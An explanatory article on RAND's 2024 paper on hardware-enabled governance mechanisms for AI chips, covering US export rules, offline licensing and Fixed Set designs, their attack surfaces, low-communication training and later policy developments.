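# Gabriel Kulp and RAND's 2024 paper on AI chips that enforce export rules

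## What question was the RAND paper written to answer?

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* is an 81-page working paper about chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the US rules on exporting them. RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, published it on 18 January 2024. Gabriel Kulp wrote it with six co-authors: Daniel Gonzales, Lennart Heim, Prateek Puri, Everett Smith, Michael J. D. Vermeer and Zev Winkelman. They studied features that a chipmaker could build into an AI chip to limit what the buyer can do with it. If the limits were strong enough, the US government could exempt the chips from rules that would otherwise require its permission to export them.

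Research institutes use working papers to circulate work early, usually before a formal report. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists Kulp, the RAND paper's first-named author, as a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND at the time.

### Why the United States controls AI chips

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on most items that have both civilian and military uses. Each item on its list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which an exporter checks against the destination to find out whether the sale needs a licence.

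The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, brought advanced AI chips into this system. The controls on the chips and on computers containing them took effect on 21 October, according to a press release from the bureau (2022).

In the rule that revised the controls a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified them by arguing that advanced chips are used to train AI models that can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Officials also expected AI to make military decisions faster and more accurate, and they were worried about its use in cyberattacks, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic missiles. They wrote that China's government wanted the chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States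 and its allies.

Controls of this kind also cost American companies sales, and BIS wrote that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". In the public comments on the 2022 rule, one member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule was too broad and that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put only US products at a disadvantage. It therefore had reason to want a way to allow chip exports without creating the danger the controls were meant to prevent.

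### Which chips and computers the rules cover

Two export classification numbers matter for the RAND paper. ECCN 3A090 covers the chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip at or above the main 3A090 limit. A server full of AI chips therefore needs a licence, just as loose chips do.

BIS rewrote both entries in October 2023, with effect from 17 November. It had learned that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. Commenters had also complained that they could calculate a chip's speed in several ways under the old text. The new text therefore measures speed by total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as:

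TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The exporter adds this up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate computes A × B + C, and training a neural network consists largely of such steps. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies, and including it puts different number formats on one scale. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones has the same TPP in both formats. If the formats give different values, the exporter uses the highest.

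The American company NVIDIA, for example, lists a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the SXM version of its H100 data-centre chip. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that exploits a regular pattern of zeros in a network's numbers and, according to NVIDIA, doubles the speed. BIS counts the speed without sparsity, about 989 trillion operations a second. NVIDIA's figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives the TPP, about 15,800. That is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

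If the rules limited only TPP, buyers could get round them by buying a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the logic circuitry made with newer, non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres is at less than half the 4,800 TPP limit, but its density of about 6.7 puts it in the strictest tier. The full set of limits was as follows.

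| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800. For lower-tier data-centre chips and the fastest consumer chips, BIS created a lighter procedure. A company that wants to export these chips to China notifies BIS at least 25 days ahead and may ship them if BIS clears the notification.

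The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement for chips beyond China and Macau. It added three groups of countries on BIS's security lists, except those that also appear on certain lists of more trusted destinations. BIS was responding to diversion, since Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and had used data centres outside China. The agency would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for China and Macau. For most of the newly added countries it would apply a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country in the most restricted group.

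### What BIS asked for

These limits all apply to individual chips, but the danger BIS described comes from large numbers of chips working together on one model. A hospital in a restricted country that wants eight H100s for medical imaging faces the same licence requirement as a military laboratory that wants ten thousand. Officials were aware of this, and at the end of the 2023 rule they listed seven questions for public comment. The second is headed "Developing technical solutions to exempt items otherwise classified under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090". The RAND paper's subtitle is the same phrase with the abbreviation spelled out.

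Under that heading, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for ways to stop a controlled chip from working "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train large dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses. The bureau could then exempt chips with such a limit from the two classifications. It wanted specific proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of how long they would take to bring to market, how much that would cost, and how much demand there would be for the resulting products. It also invited hardware-based ideas other than its own.

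Their own idea was a closed group of chips. A product might contain up to, for example, 256 AI chips with fast links to one another, but the group as a whole could exchange data with the outside world at no more than 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. For comparison, NVIDIA says a single H100 can communicate with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second. Chips that train a model jointly must keep exchanging intermediate results, so a link that slow would make it very hard for several groups to act as one large machine. Training within a group would go on as usual, and BIS expected this to permit AI training "at a small or medium scale".

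The agency did not define those words or say how much computation makes a model large. Designers had an example group size and link speed to work with, but no stated amount of training that the mechanism had to prevent. This omission matters when judging any proposal, because a patient user can partly make up for a small group of chips by running it for longer.

RAND published the paper a month after BIS's comment deadline of 18 December 2023. The subtitle's wording leaves little doubt that the paper was written to answer BIS's question. But the wording does not show that RAND filed the paper as a formal comment, and the abstract does not present it as one.

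The question just before it on the BIS list dealt with the same danger, but was about how cloud companies, which rent out computing power, might recognise customers who are building large models. A cloud company can at least observe its customers, but a chipmaker can't see how a buyer abroad uses its chip, so any rule about that use has to be built into the chip.

### What a hardware-enabled mechanism is

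The RAND authors call such a built-in rule a hardware-enabled governance mechanism, or HEM. Later writers mostly say "hardware-enabled mechanism". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines HEMs as mechanisms "built into data center AI hardware to serve specific security and governance objectives" (CNAS, 2024).

Some phones use a related technology to run only software that the manufacturer has approved. The owner can open the phone and erase it, but the phone will not start an altered operating system. It checks software before running it, and the check relies on two things that an AI chip can also have.

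One is firmware, the basic software stored on a device that starts it up and controls its hardware directly. On an AI chip, firmware can control things such as how fast the processor runs or which connections are open. Because firmware sits beneath the programs a user installs, a limit placed there applies to whatever program the user runs.

The other is the digital signature, a number attached to a message that proves who approved it and that nobody has changed it since. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. In a toy version of RSA, a long-established signature scheme, the public key might be the numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by raising 16 to the 3rd power and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches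 the message. A different message would not have matched. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which keeps an outsider from working out the secret one. A phone maker signs each version of its software this way, and the phone, which holds the public key, refuses any version whose signature fails the check.

A device can also sign statements about itself for outsiders to check. In attestation, the device uses its own secret key to sign a statement about its identity or state, such as which firmware it is running. Anyone who knows the matching public key can check the statement without trusting the device's owner. The BIS example depends on something close to this. Each chip would give the others a cryptographic signature so that they could recognise it as a member of the group. It would keep its secret key in a "tamperproof silicon root-of-trust", a small protected part of the chip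 on which its other security checks depend.

Protected hardware of this general kind was already on sale. NVIDIA describes the H100 as the first AI accelerator with built-in confidential computing, which isolates a customer's data and programs while the chip works on them. That feature protects the customer from outsiders, whereas a HEM for export control has to enforce a rule on a customer who has physical access to the chip and may have the resources of a state. A blogger writing as struct (2024) described the RAND proposal, and an earlier one from CNAS, as a combination of attestation and tamper detection. The blogger compared both proposals to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games they have paid for. The comparison is fair as far as the design goes, because digital rights management also makes a device enforce someone else's rule on its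 owner.

According to RAND's abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the authors explore the export control policy objectives that HEMs can support, the threats HEMs might face, the attacks that might compromise them and the measures that might protect them. The 2023 rule indicates what such objectives would be in practice: keeping exported chips out of very large training runs, making diverted chips less useful to whoever ends up with them, and leaving ordinary commercial buyers alone. The authors discuss two mechanisms, offline licensing and the Fixed Set. The Fixed Set closely resembles the agency's own example. Most of the topics in the abstract concern attack and defence, which fits a request for proposals that would be "difficult to circumvent".

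## How would offline licensing and the Fixed Set work?

Under offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid digital licence, which runs out after a set amount of work. A regulator can therefore stop one customer's chips by declining to renew. Under the Fixed Set, a chip works for as long as its owner likes, but it can exchange data quickly only with a small, predetermined group of other chips. This limits how many chips any customer can combine.

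### One licence from issue to expiry

The RAND authors divide a licensing system into licences, meters and throttling actions, according to O'Gara and colleagues. The licence is a small file stating how much work one particular chip may do, and is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. The meter is a counter on the chip. The throttling action is what the chip does when its allowance runs out, which can be shutting down, slowing down, or losing one ability, such as moving data to memory at full speed.

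The choice of meter determines what the regulator rations. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a list from the RAND paper of quantities a chip could count and the kind of work each one indicates.

| What the chip counts | What the count indicates |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point arithmetic units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer arithmetic units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
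| Data moved to and from memory | Model weights, intermediate results, batches of training data |
| Data sent over fast chip-to-chip links | Training or running a model across several chips |
| Data sent over PCIe, the general connection to the rest of the computer | Saving copies of a model, training across several chips, loading data |
| Energy used, or clock cycles | How heavily the owner is using the chip |

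A regulator worried only about training across many chips could in principle ration traffic on the fast links between them and leave everything else unrestricted. But companies also use those links to run models too big for one chip, so the regulator could not distinguish training from running a model by the amount of traffic alone.

Suppose a chip's owner wants a licence for 10²¹ operations, and the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, about 40 per cent of the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. The owner reads the chip's identity number and sends it with an application to the licence provider, perhaps a government agency. If the agency approves, it writes a file containing the identity number, the allowance and a serial number, and signs the file with its secret key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the owner can receive the licence over a network or on physical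 media. The licensing counts as offline because the chip never has to connect to the agency.

The chip then makes several checks, which Petrie (2024) worked out in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. It checks the signature with the agency's public key, so the owner can't forge a licence. It compares the licence's identity number with its own, so the owner can't use one licence on several chips. It also rejects any serial number that is not higher than the last one it accepted, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. If any check fails, the chip reports that it has no licence and does no computing. If every check passes, it records the serial number, adds 10²¹ operations to its allowance and starts counting down. At full use, the allowance lasts about 29 days. The chip then looks for another licence and stops if it finds none.

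The meter also counts repeated calculations. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations would use up part of the owner's licence.

A very large training run would need many licences of this size. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. To reach that figure, a developer with 10,000 of these chips would need ten licences per chip and about 290 days of continuous running. The agency could stop the run at any renewal.

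If a dealer diverts the chip to a restricted country on the tenth day, it may keep working for another 19 days. After that, the new owner needs a licence made out to that chip's identity number, and only the agency can sign one. But the chip doesn't detect that it has moved, so it will keep running if the original buyer continues to apply for licences and pass them on, and the agency believes the applications. Petrie therefore suggests unannounced inspections, after which the agency would stop licensing any missing chip.

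### Licensing through firmware or a security module

Petrie wanted the simplest version that a chipmaker could release quickly, so the whole mechanism is in firmware. A chipmaker could load it onto new chips and send it as an update to chips already in customers' data centres. The firmware counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because every AI chip can already track them and they approximate time in use. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

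Two organisations hold secret keys. The chipmaker signs the firmware so that the chip won't start with a version that lacks the licence check. The regulator signs the licences, and the firmware contains the regulator's public key to verify them. Petrie would let chipmakers distribute the licence files but not make the licensing decisions, since they have an interest in not refusing customers. Several regulators might also have to sign each licence, so that a thief would need more than one key.

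Recording which licences have been used is awkward because the chip must keep the record even without power, and the owner must not be able to rewrite it. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow once to make a permanent mark, but a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one, a chip running continuously for five years would need nearly 240 for eight-day licences and about 63 for 29-day ones. Shorter licences give the regulator more control but use up the fuses sooner. Petrie also offers a version that needs no such record, in which the chip generates a new request each time it starts and the regulator signs it.

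The chip also loses the unspent part of a licence whenever it powers off. This inconveniences honest owners but makes smuggling harder, because a chip has to be unplugged for shipping. A smuggled chip would arrive with no allowance except unused licences its owner had saved. To prevent such saving, Petrie would have regulators ask for proof that a chip had used its old licences before they issued more.

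Petrie concluded from NVIDIA's public documentation that the H100 probably already has the necessary security features, but did not establish how much of its protected memory is free. Petrie's rough estimate was three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and deployment within a year. The design existed only on paper, but O'Gara and colleagues point to a commercial version of the idea, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a follow-up to Petrie's design, moves authorisation checks from firmware into thousands of small security blocks across a future chip, each working separately.

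Petrie credits the licensing idea to the RAND paper and CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, published ten days earlier in 2024. In the CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers use the term "operating licenses" and put the licence check in a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. A manufacturer or regulator periodically renews the licence key, and the module blocks the chip if the key has lapsed or the chip's firmware or software is out of date. Petrie's version is weaker on updates, because a chip can keep running an old, flawed release until its owner installs a newer one. CNAS saw firmware licensing as a first stage, useful for exports to places where diversion is likely, and estimated that properly secured hardware would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

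### Closing the group

Licensing requires a regulator to keep making decisions for years after a sale, while the Fixed Set moves most decisions to before the sale. The product's assembler, presumably the manufacturer, groups chips into a "pod" and authorises each chip to connect only with the others in it. As in the BIS example, each chip uses its root of trust to prove that it belongs, outside chips get no fast link, and data leaving the pod must go through a deliberately slow connection. The chips also test for altered firmware or extra chips, and disable themselves if they find either.

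Under the Fixed Set, the owner has no license to renew, but repairs are harder. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and the pod is designed to keep out any chip that wasn't originally part of it, including a replacement. O'Gara and colleagues list how to swap one in securely as an open research question.

The slow connection matters because of how companies train large models. They run many copies of the model at once, each on different data. After every step, each copy has produced a list of small corrections, called a gradient, with one number for each of the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts). The copies have to average their lists before the next step can begin. With 70 billion parameters and two bytes for each number, one list comes to 140 gigabytes. As an illustration, this is how long a pod would take to send it at various speeds:

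| Speed of the connection | Time to send 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 3 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte a second, as in the BIS example | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 19 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 39 hours |

Over 10,000 steps, the exchanges would take about 8 hours at 400 gigabits a second and 130 days at 1 gigabit a second. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training cluster that uses the faster speed. Each of its 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips has 400 gigabits a second for traffic between racks and a far faster link to the 71 other chips in its own rack.

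Inference, or answering users' queries, needs much less bandwidth between pods than training does. One copy of a model may need dozens of chips with fast links between them, but they can all fit in one pod. The copy doesn't exchange data with other copies, so only the questions and answers cross the pod's boundary. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) roughly estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 100 gigabytes a second in and out of each node (a closely linked group of chips). A 72-chip node answering queries would need about 1.4 megabytes a second.

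### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit Kulp and his co-authors with the idea of the Fixed Set, and they tested a minimal version of the bandwidth limit on real hardware. Aaron Scher of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, supervised the project. They were thinking more about international agreements than exports, and wanted a way for AI companies to show that their chips were serving customers and not training new models.

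They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, connected by a 100-gigabit link. A program on each server reported the traffic every 15 seconds. They trained two small language models across the servers, then had the cluster answer text queries and generate images and short videos. Training traffic averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, while text queries took about 10 kilobytes a second. They proposed a general limit of 1 to 10 megabits a second. For their own cluster, they chose 1 megabyte (8 megabits) a second, with an alert if total traffic exceeded 2 gigabytes in an hour.

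They write that with a hard limit at that level, the training runs could not finish in a reasonable time, while all three kinds of inference stayed below the limit. They give no measured slowdown for training or inference, and mention a hundredfold slowdown of training only as an example of what a reasonable limit would achieve.

Inference has less room under this limit than those averages suggest. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second with only one request every two seconds, and the 72-chip node in the DeepSeek-R1 estimate would exceed the limit. Loading a model onto the chips would also exceed it, and the two researchers suggest making exceptions for this. They accept that each cluster may need its own limit. Two parties negotiating an agreement can manage that, but it is harder for a manufacturer, who has to choose one limit for a product before knowing what the customer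 will run on it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the test was small, with four chips and small models, far short of a production cluster. The monitoring program also ran on the computers of the party under inspection, who could easily falsify its reports. They warn that the mechanism suits pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy stage of building a model, better than it suits reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the results, so most of the work is inference. Judging by the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this is a serious gap. Beam's developers pretrained it on 6,144 chips for 22 days, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, with roughly four or five chips generating attempts for every one that was training.

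### Training that communicates rarely

The Fixed Set depends on pods having to communicate often, and researchers have been finding ways to train with less frequent communication for reasons unrelated to export controls. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, often hundreds, before the groups average their results. In the illustration above, averaging every 500 steps would cut the communication time over a 1-gigabit connection from 19 minutes a step to just over 2 seconds, about the same as ordinary training at 400 gigabits a second.

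Training this way loses some efficiency, though how much is still disputed. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites reductions in communication by a factor of up to 500 for models of up to 10 billion parameters, and results as good as ordinary training with up to eight copies. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), with the same amount of computing, the final model gets worse as developers add groups or wait longer between exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), by contrast, reports work in which the method sometimes beat ordinary training and improved as models grew. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over connections of 100 megabits a second costs about three times as much as training in one place. The limit in the BIS example is 80 times that speed, so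 it now looks much too loose.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin reply that inference needs so little bandwidth that regulators can set the limit far lower. They ran DiLoCo on their own cluster, with an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which triggered their alert.

An alert only helps if somebody is watching, so an exported pod would have to rely on the hard limit. By the two researchers' figures, that limit of one megabyte a second is about a two-thousandth of the traffic in the ordinary training run, and DiLoCo needed about a hundredth of the data, so the exchanges alone would take roughly twenty times as long as the whole ordinary run. That is a large slowdown, but well short of a hundredfold. The researchers concede that better methods may one day fit under the limit.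 *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that powerful AI might itself invent new algorithms quickly, in which case its author sees no fundamental reason why bandwidth limits would have to slow research. A manufacturer also can't easily tighten the limit on pods it has already sold unless it has built in a secure way to do so.

### What each mechanism can and cannot restrict

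O'Gara and colleagues observe that low-communication training weakens licensing much less than it weakens the Fixed Set, because each chip uses up its allowance however it is connected. Licensing can restrict who uses a chip and how much computing they get in total, but a general-use licence does not restrict what they use it for. Once the agency has approved an owner, the same licence covers medical imaging and missile design, and the agency has no further say until the next renewal.

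Unlike offline licensing, the Fixed Set limits the size of a training run without anyone having to judge the owner, but it doesn't stop a smuggled pod from working. It also permits any training that fits inside the pod. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a pod of 256 would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, roughly a thirtieth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. Because the limit is a number of chips, it also loosens as chips get faster.

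*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) divides the work between the two mechanisms, with fixed sets to prevent unauthorised training and offline licensing to restrict who uses the chips and where. BIS had asked specifically about large-scale training, which the Fixed Set addresses more directly. A hospital that wanted eight chips could buy a small pod and would not need to apply for anything afterwards, while a military laboratory that bought 10,000 chips would have about forty separate pods of 256 chips each. But if the laboratory only wanted to run a model that was already trained, the forty pods would serve it almost as well as one large cluster, and only refusing it a licence would hinder it.

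## Could the mechanisms resist attack and be adopted?

Both mechanisms have to keep working even if the person holding the chip wants to break them. The export rules are meant to hold back governments, and a government can buy spare chips to practise on and spend years developing an attack.

The RAND paper starts from security features already on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review that draws on the paper, reports its findings that the H100 has secret keys fused into the chip at the factory, a start-up check that accepts only signed firmware, and remote attestation. The chip also records its operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power use. To turn these features into a licensing system, a chipmaker would add logic that compares the readings with a maximum set by the licence. In RAND's example, a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1 per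 cent of its performance, so 10,000 expired chips could do roughly the work of 100 licensed ones.

NVIDIA designed these features to protect cloud customers' data, and according to the RAND paper they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI computing.) Ansari considers the counters especially weak because they exist for debugging and firmware can access them. The RAND authors concluded that HEMs needed more research before anyone could be sure they would be secure in an adversary's possession. On that finding, BIS could not yet have relied on HEMs to exempt chips bound for a hostile buyer.

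### Who might attack, and how

Ansari argues that tamper resistance is a matter of degree, and sorts attackers by their resources. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can in principle fix. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could also physically attack some chips with equipment anyone can buy. Governments have specialist laboratories and could take apart almost any single chip, but doing this to thousands would be too expensive even for them. Ansari thinks a government would do more damage by corrupting the design or the factory, since one change there would affect every chip in a production run.

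The later licensing designs propose protections against most of these attacks.

| Class of attack | Proposed protection |
|---|---|
| Forging, copying or reusing a licence | Signatures, chip identity numbers and serial numbers |
| Altering the firmware | A start-up check that accepts only signed firmware |
| Computing by a route that avoids the licence check | An audit of the chip's layout, to confirm that every route passes several security blocks |
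| Causing errors so that the chip skips a check | Many separate checks, and detectors that reset the usage allowance |
| Opening the chip, or reading its secrets from side channels | Sealed enclosures that erase the secrets when someone breaks in, and circuits that leak less |
| Stealing the keys that sign licences | Secure key management by the regulator |

A side channel is an unintended physical signal, such as a chip's power draw, that reveals what the chip is computing. Petrie's firmware design covers the first two rows, but Petrie acknowledges that it is still vulnerable to physical attack unless the chipmaker also changes the hardware.

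*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* addresses the harder case of a state that has the chips and is openly trying to unlock them. The design's main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so an attack that freed a few dozen at great expense would not defeat it. This fits the BIS request, which was about very large training runs. The design also has to guard against misuse of the security blocks themselves, because an attacker who controlled them could shut down an honest owner's chips or secretly copy data from them.

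The blocks themselves appear to need little silicon. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use the equivalent of about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against side channels and induced errors, judging by what such protection requires in smartcards and payment terminals.

### Rohlf's objections

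Chris Rohlf, the blogger behind struct, recommended the RAND and CNAS papers to readers but doubted that a HEM would hold up for long. Rohlf was most worried about a flaw that every chip shares. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state spends $20 million to find a software flaw that lets it disable the licence check on 10,000 chips. Unlocking another 10,000 would cost almost nothing more. If the state instead had to spend $20,000 extracting a different secret from each chip, unlocking the first 10,000 would cost $200 million, and so would the next 10,000. Rohlf wants a design of the second kind, in which an attacker's costs rise at least in proportion to the number of chips.

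If each chip has its own secret key, a stolen key unlocks only one chip. Dividing enforcement among thousands of blocks helps against physical attacks, but a mistake in the block's design would appear in every copy. The best defence against such mistakes is to keep the critical part simple and let outsiders examine it. Ansari describes a design called FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), which puts enforcement in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure. Its designers recommend open-source parts for that processor so the public can audit it. They also concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

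Open designs make a shared flaw less likely but don't rule one out, and Rohlf points out that repairs would be difficult once an adversary has the chips. The CNAS plan to block chips with outdated firmware gives an honest owner a reason to install repairs, but not an owner who has already disabled the check. Building the check into fixed circuits instead of firmware makes it harder to break, but replacing the chip may then be the only way to fix a flaw.

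Rohlf thinks a HEM must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. CNAS had cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the phone that has largely withstood attack. Rohlf accepts the example but expects an adversary to spend far more on defeating export controls than anyone spends on breaking into phones.

Ansari argues for a lower standard that distinguishes tamper resistance, which makes physical interference hard, from tamper evidence, which makes it visible afterwards. Companies and non-state groups would have to face enough resistance to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against states, it would be enough for an attack to leave traces that someone can later find. The International Atomic Energy Agency works similarly. It can't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material, but it has a good chance of finding out.

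That lower standard suits some exports better than others. The agency's inspectors visit countries that have agreed to admit them. A hospital or cloud company might similarly accept inspections in return for an exemption, and BIS could cut off its supply if an inspector found a broken seal. But inspectors can't check a smuggled chip they can't find, so tamper evidence doesn't help there, and Rohlf's demand for a very strong design still applies.

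Rohlf's remaining objection is that a HEM gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has one, because an adversary will use the chips that don't. Those include chips sold before the mechanism existed and chips made in China, which had signalled that it would start 18 or more semiconductor projects in 2024. The objection is strong against any plan to control AI computing worldwide, but weaker against the exemption BIS had in mind, under which chips without a HEM would still need an export licence. To assess that exemption, BIS would need to know whether the exempt chips gave a buyer anything dangerous that it couldn't already get. If China can make equivalent chips itself, the exemption adds little to the danger, though the export controls also achieve less.

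### How close the technology is

Ansari's review, which came out in April 2026, rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. They include these:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Export controls as they exist now | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Limits on cluster size outside the chip | Near-term |
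| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip for a regulator | Requires R&D |
| Licensing enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| Networking limits built into the chip | Speculative |

Offline licensing is in the second-lowest category, "Requires R&D", which means that the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The Fixed Set is in the lowest, "Speculative", because nobody has shown a clear way to build it. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and Ansari took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed. Chipmakers may also have made progress they haven't published.

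Petrie's estimate that firmware licensing could be ready within a year seems to conflict with the rating for licensing. Most of the difference comes from the authors assuming different attackers. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay that summarises the CNAS report, explains that CNAS matched three levels of threat with three increasingly difficult kinds of HEM. The easiest is a firmware update, which would take months and lack strong security guarantees. Ansari likewise classes attestation built on existing commercial features as near-term, and says that a version that could withstand attack by a state needs research.

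The Fixed Set's low rating partly reflects doubts about its usefulness. The H100 already has fast links within a group of chips, but no chip yet enforces a low speed limit on connections outside the group. Ansari adds that training methods that communicate rarely are weakening the case for building one, and that nobody had worked out what limit would stop the largest training runs without harming legitimate work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's four-chip test is a small start on finding such a limit.

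Ansari estimates that proper hardware would take roughly six to eight years or more, combining the CNAS development estimate of 18 months to four years with four more years to get the new chips into wide use. A project begun in 2026 would finish between about 2032 and 2034, or later. Ansari also estimates that the concentration of chipmaking in a few companies, which makes such rules enforceable, could erode by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view. But an exemption could begin with the first batch of chips that had the feature, so it needs less time than a treaty covering most of the world's AI chips.

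### What BIS did with the idea

BIS does not appear to have created the exemption it asked about in 2023. In December 2024, CNAS was still urging the Commerce Department to define security features that would exempt exported chips from new restrictions. CNAS thought this would give companies a commercial reason to develop HEMs, and it also wanted public funding for the research.

In its next big rule, issued in January 2025, BIS instead expanded the controls on chips in 3A090.a and computers in 4A090.a, and imposed new ones on the weights (the learned numbers) of some advanced AI models. That May, after a change of administration, the agency announced that it would rescind the rule.

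*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed a smaller bargain within the January rule, which had an exception for modest orders with a limit of 1,700 chips. The proposal would have lowered that limit for less trusted countries and suspected smuggling hubs. Buyers there could still have gone up to 1,700, but only if the additional chips had a "High Security" certification from BIS and other agencies. This reverses RAND's starting point, because secure chips would have kept their existing allowance while controls on less secure ones tightened. The government would therefore have risked less if the certified features turned out to be weak. But the proposal depended on limits in the January rule, which BIS then abandoned.

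Washington relaxed its export policy in January 2026, but the change had nothing to do with limits built into chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how licensing that month reopened a path for NVIDIA to sell its H200 chip to China. The institute saw mixed signals, because Congress was also becoming more interested in restricting cloud access to advanced chips. Policy tightened again that November, when the Commerce Department released an interim final rule, according to Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026).

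### The Chip Security Act

Congress has worked on a different kind of chip security. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from getting advanced chips into China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable and using techniques feasible at enactment.

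The mechanism does not have to be in the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips. The Commerce Department would decide which to require.

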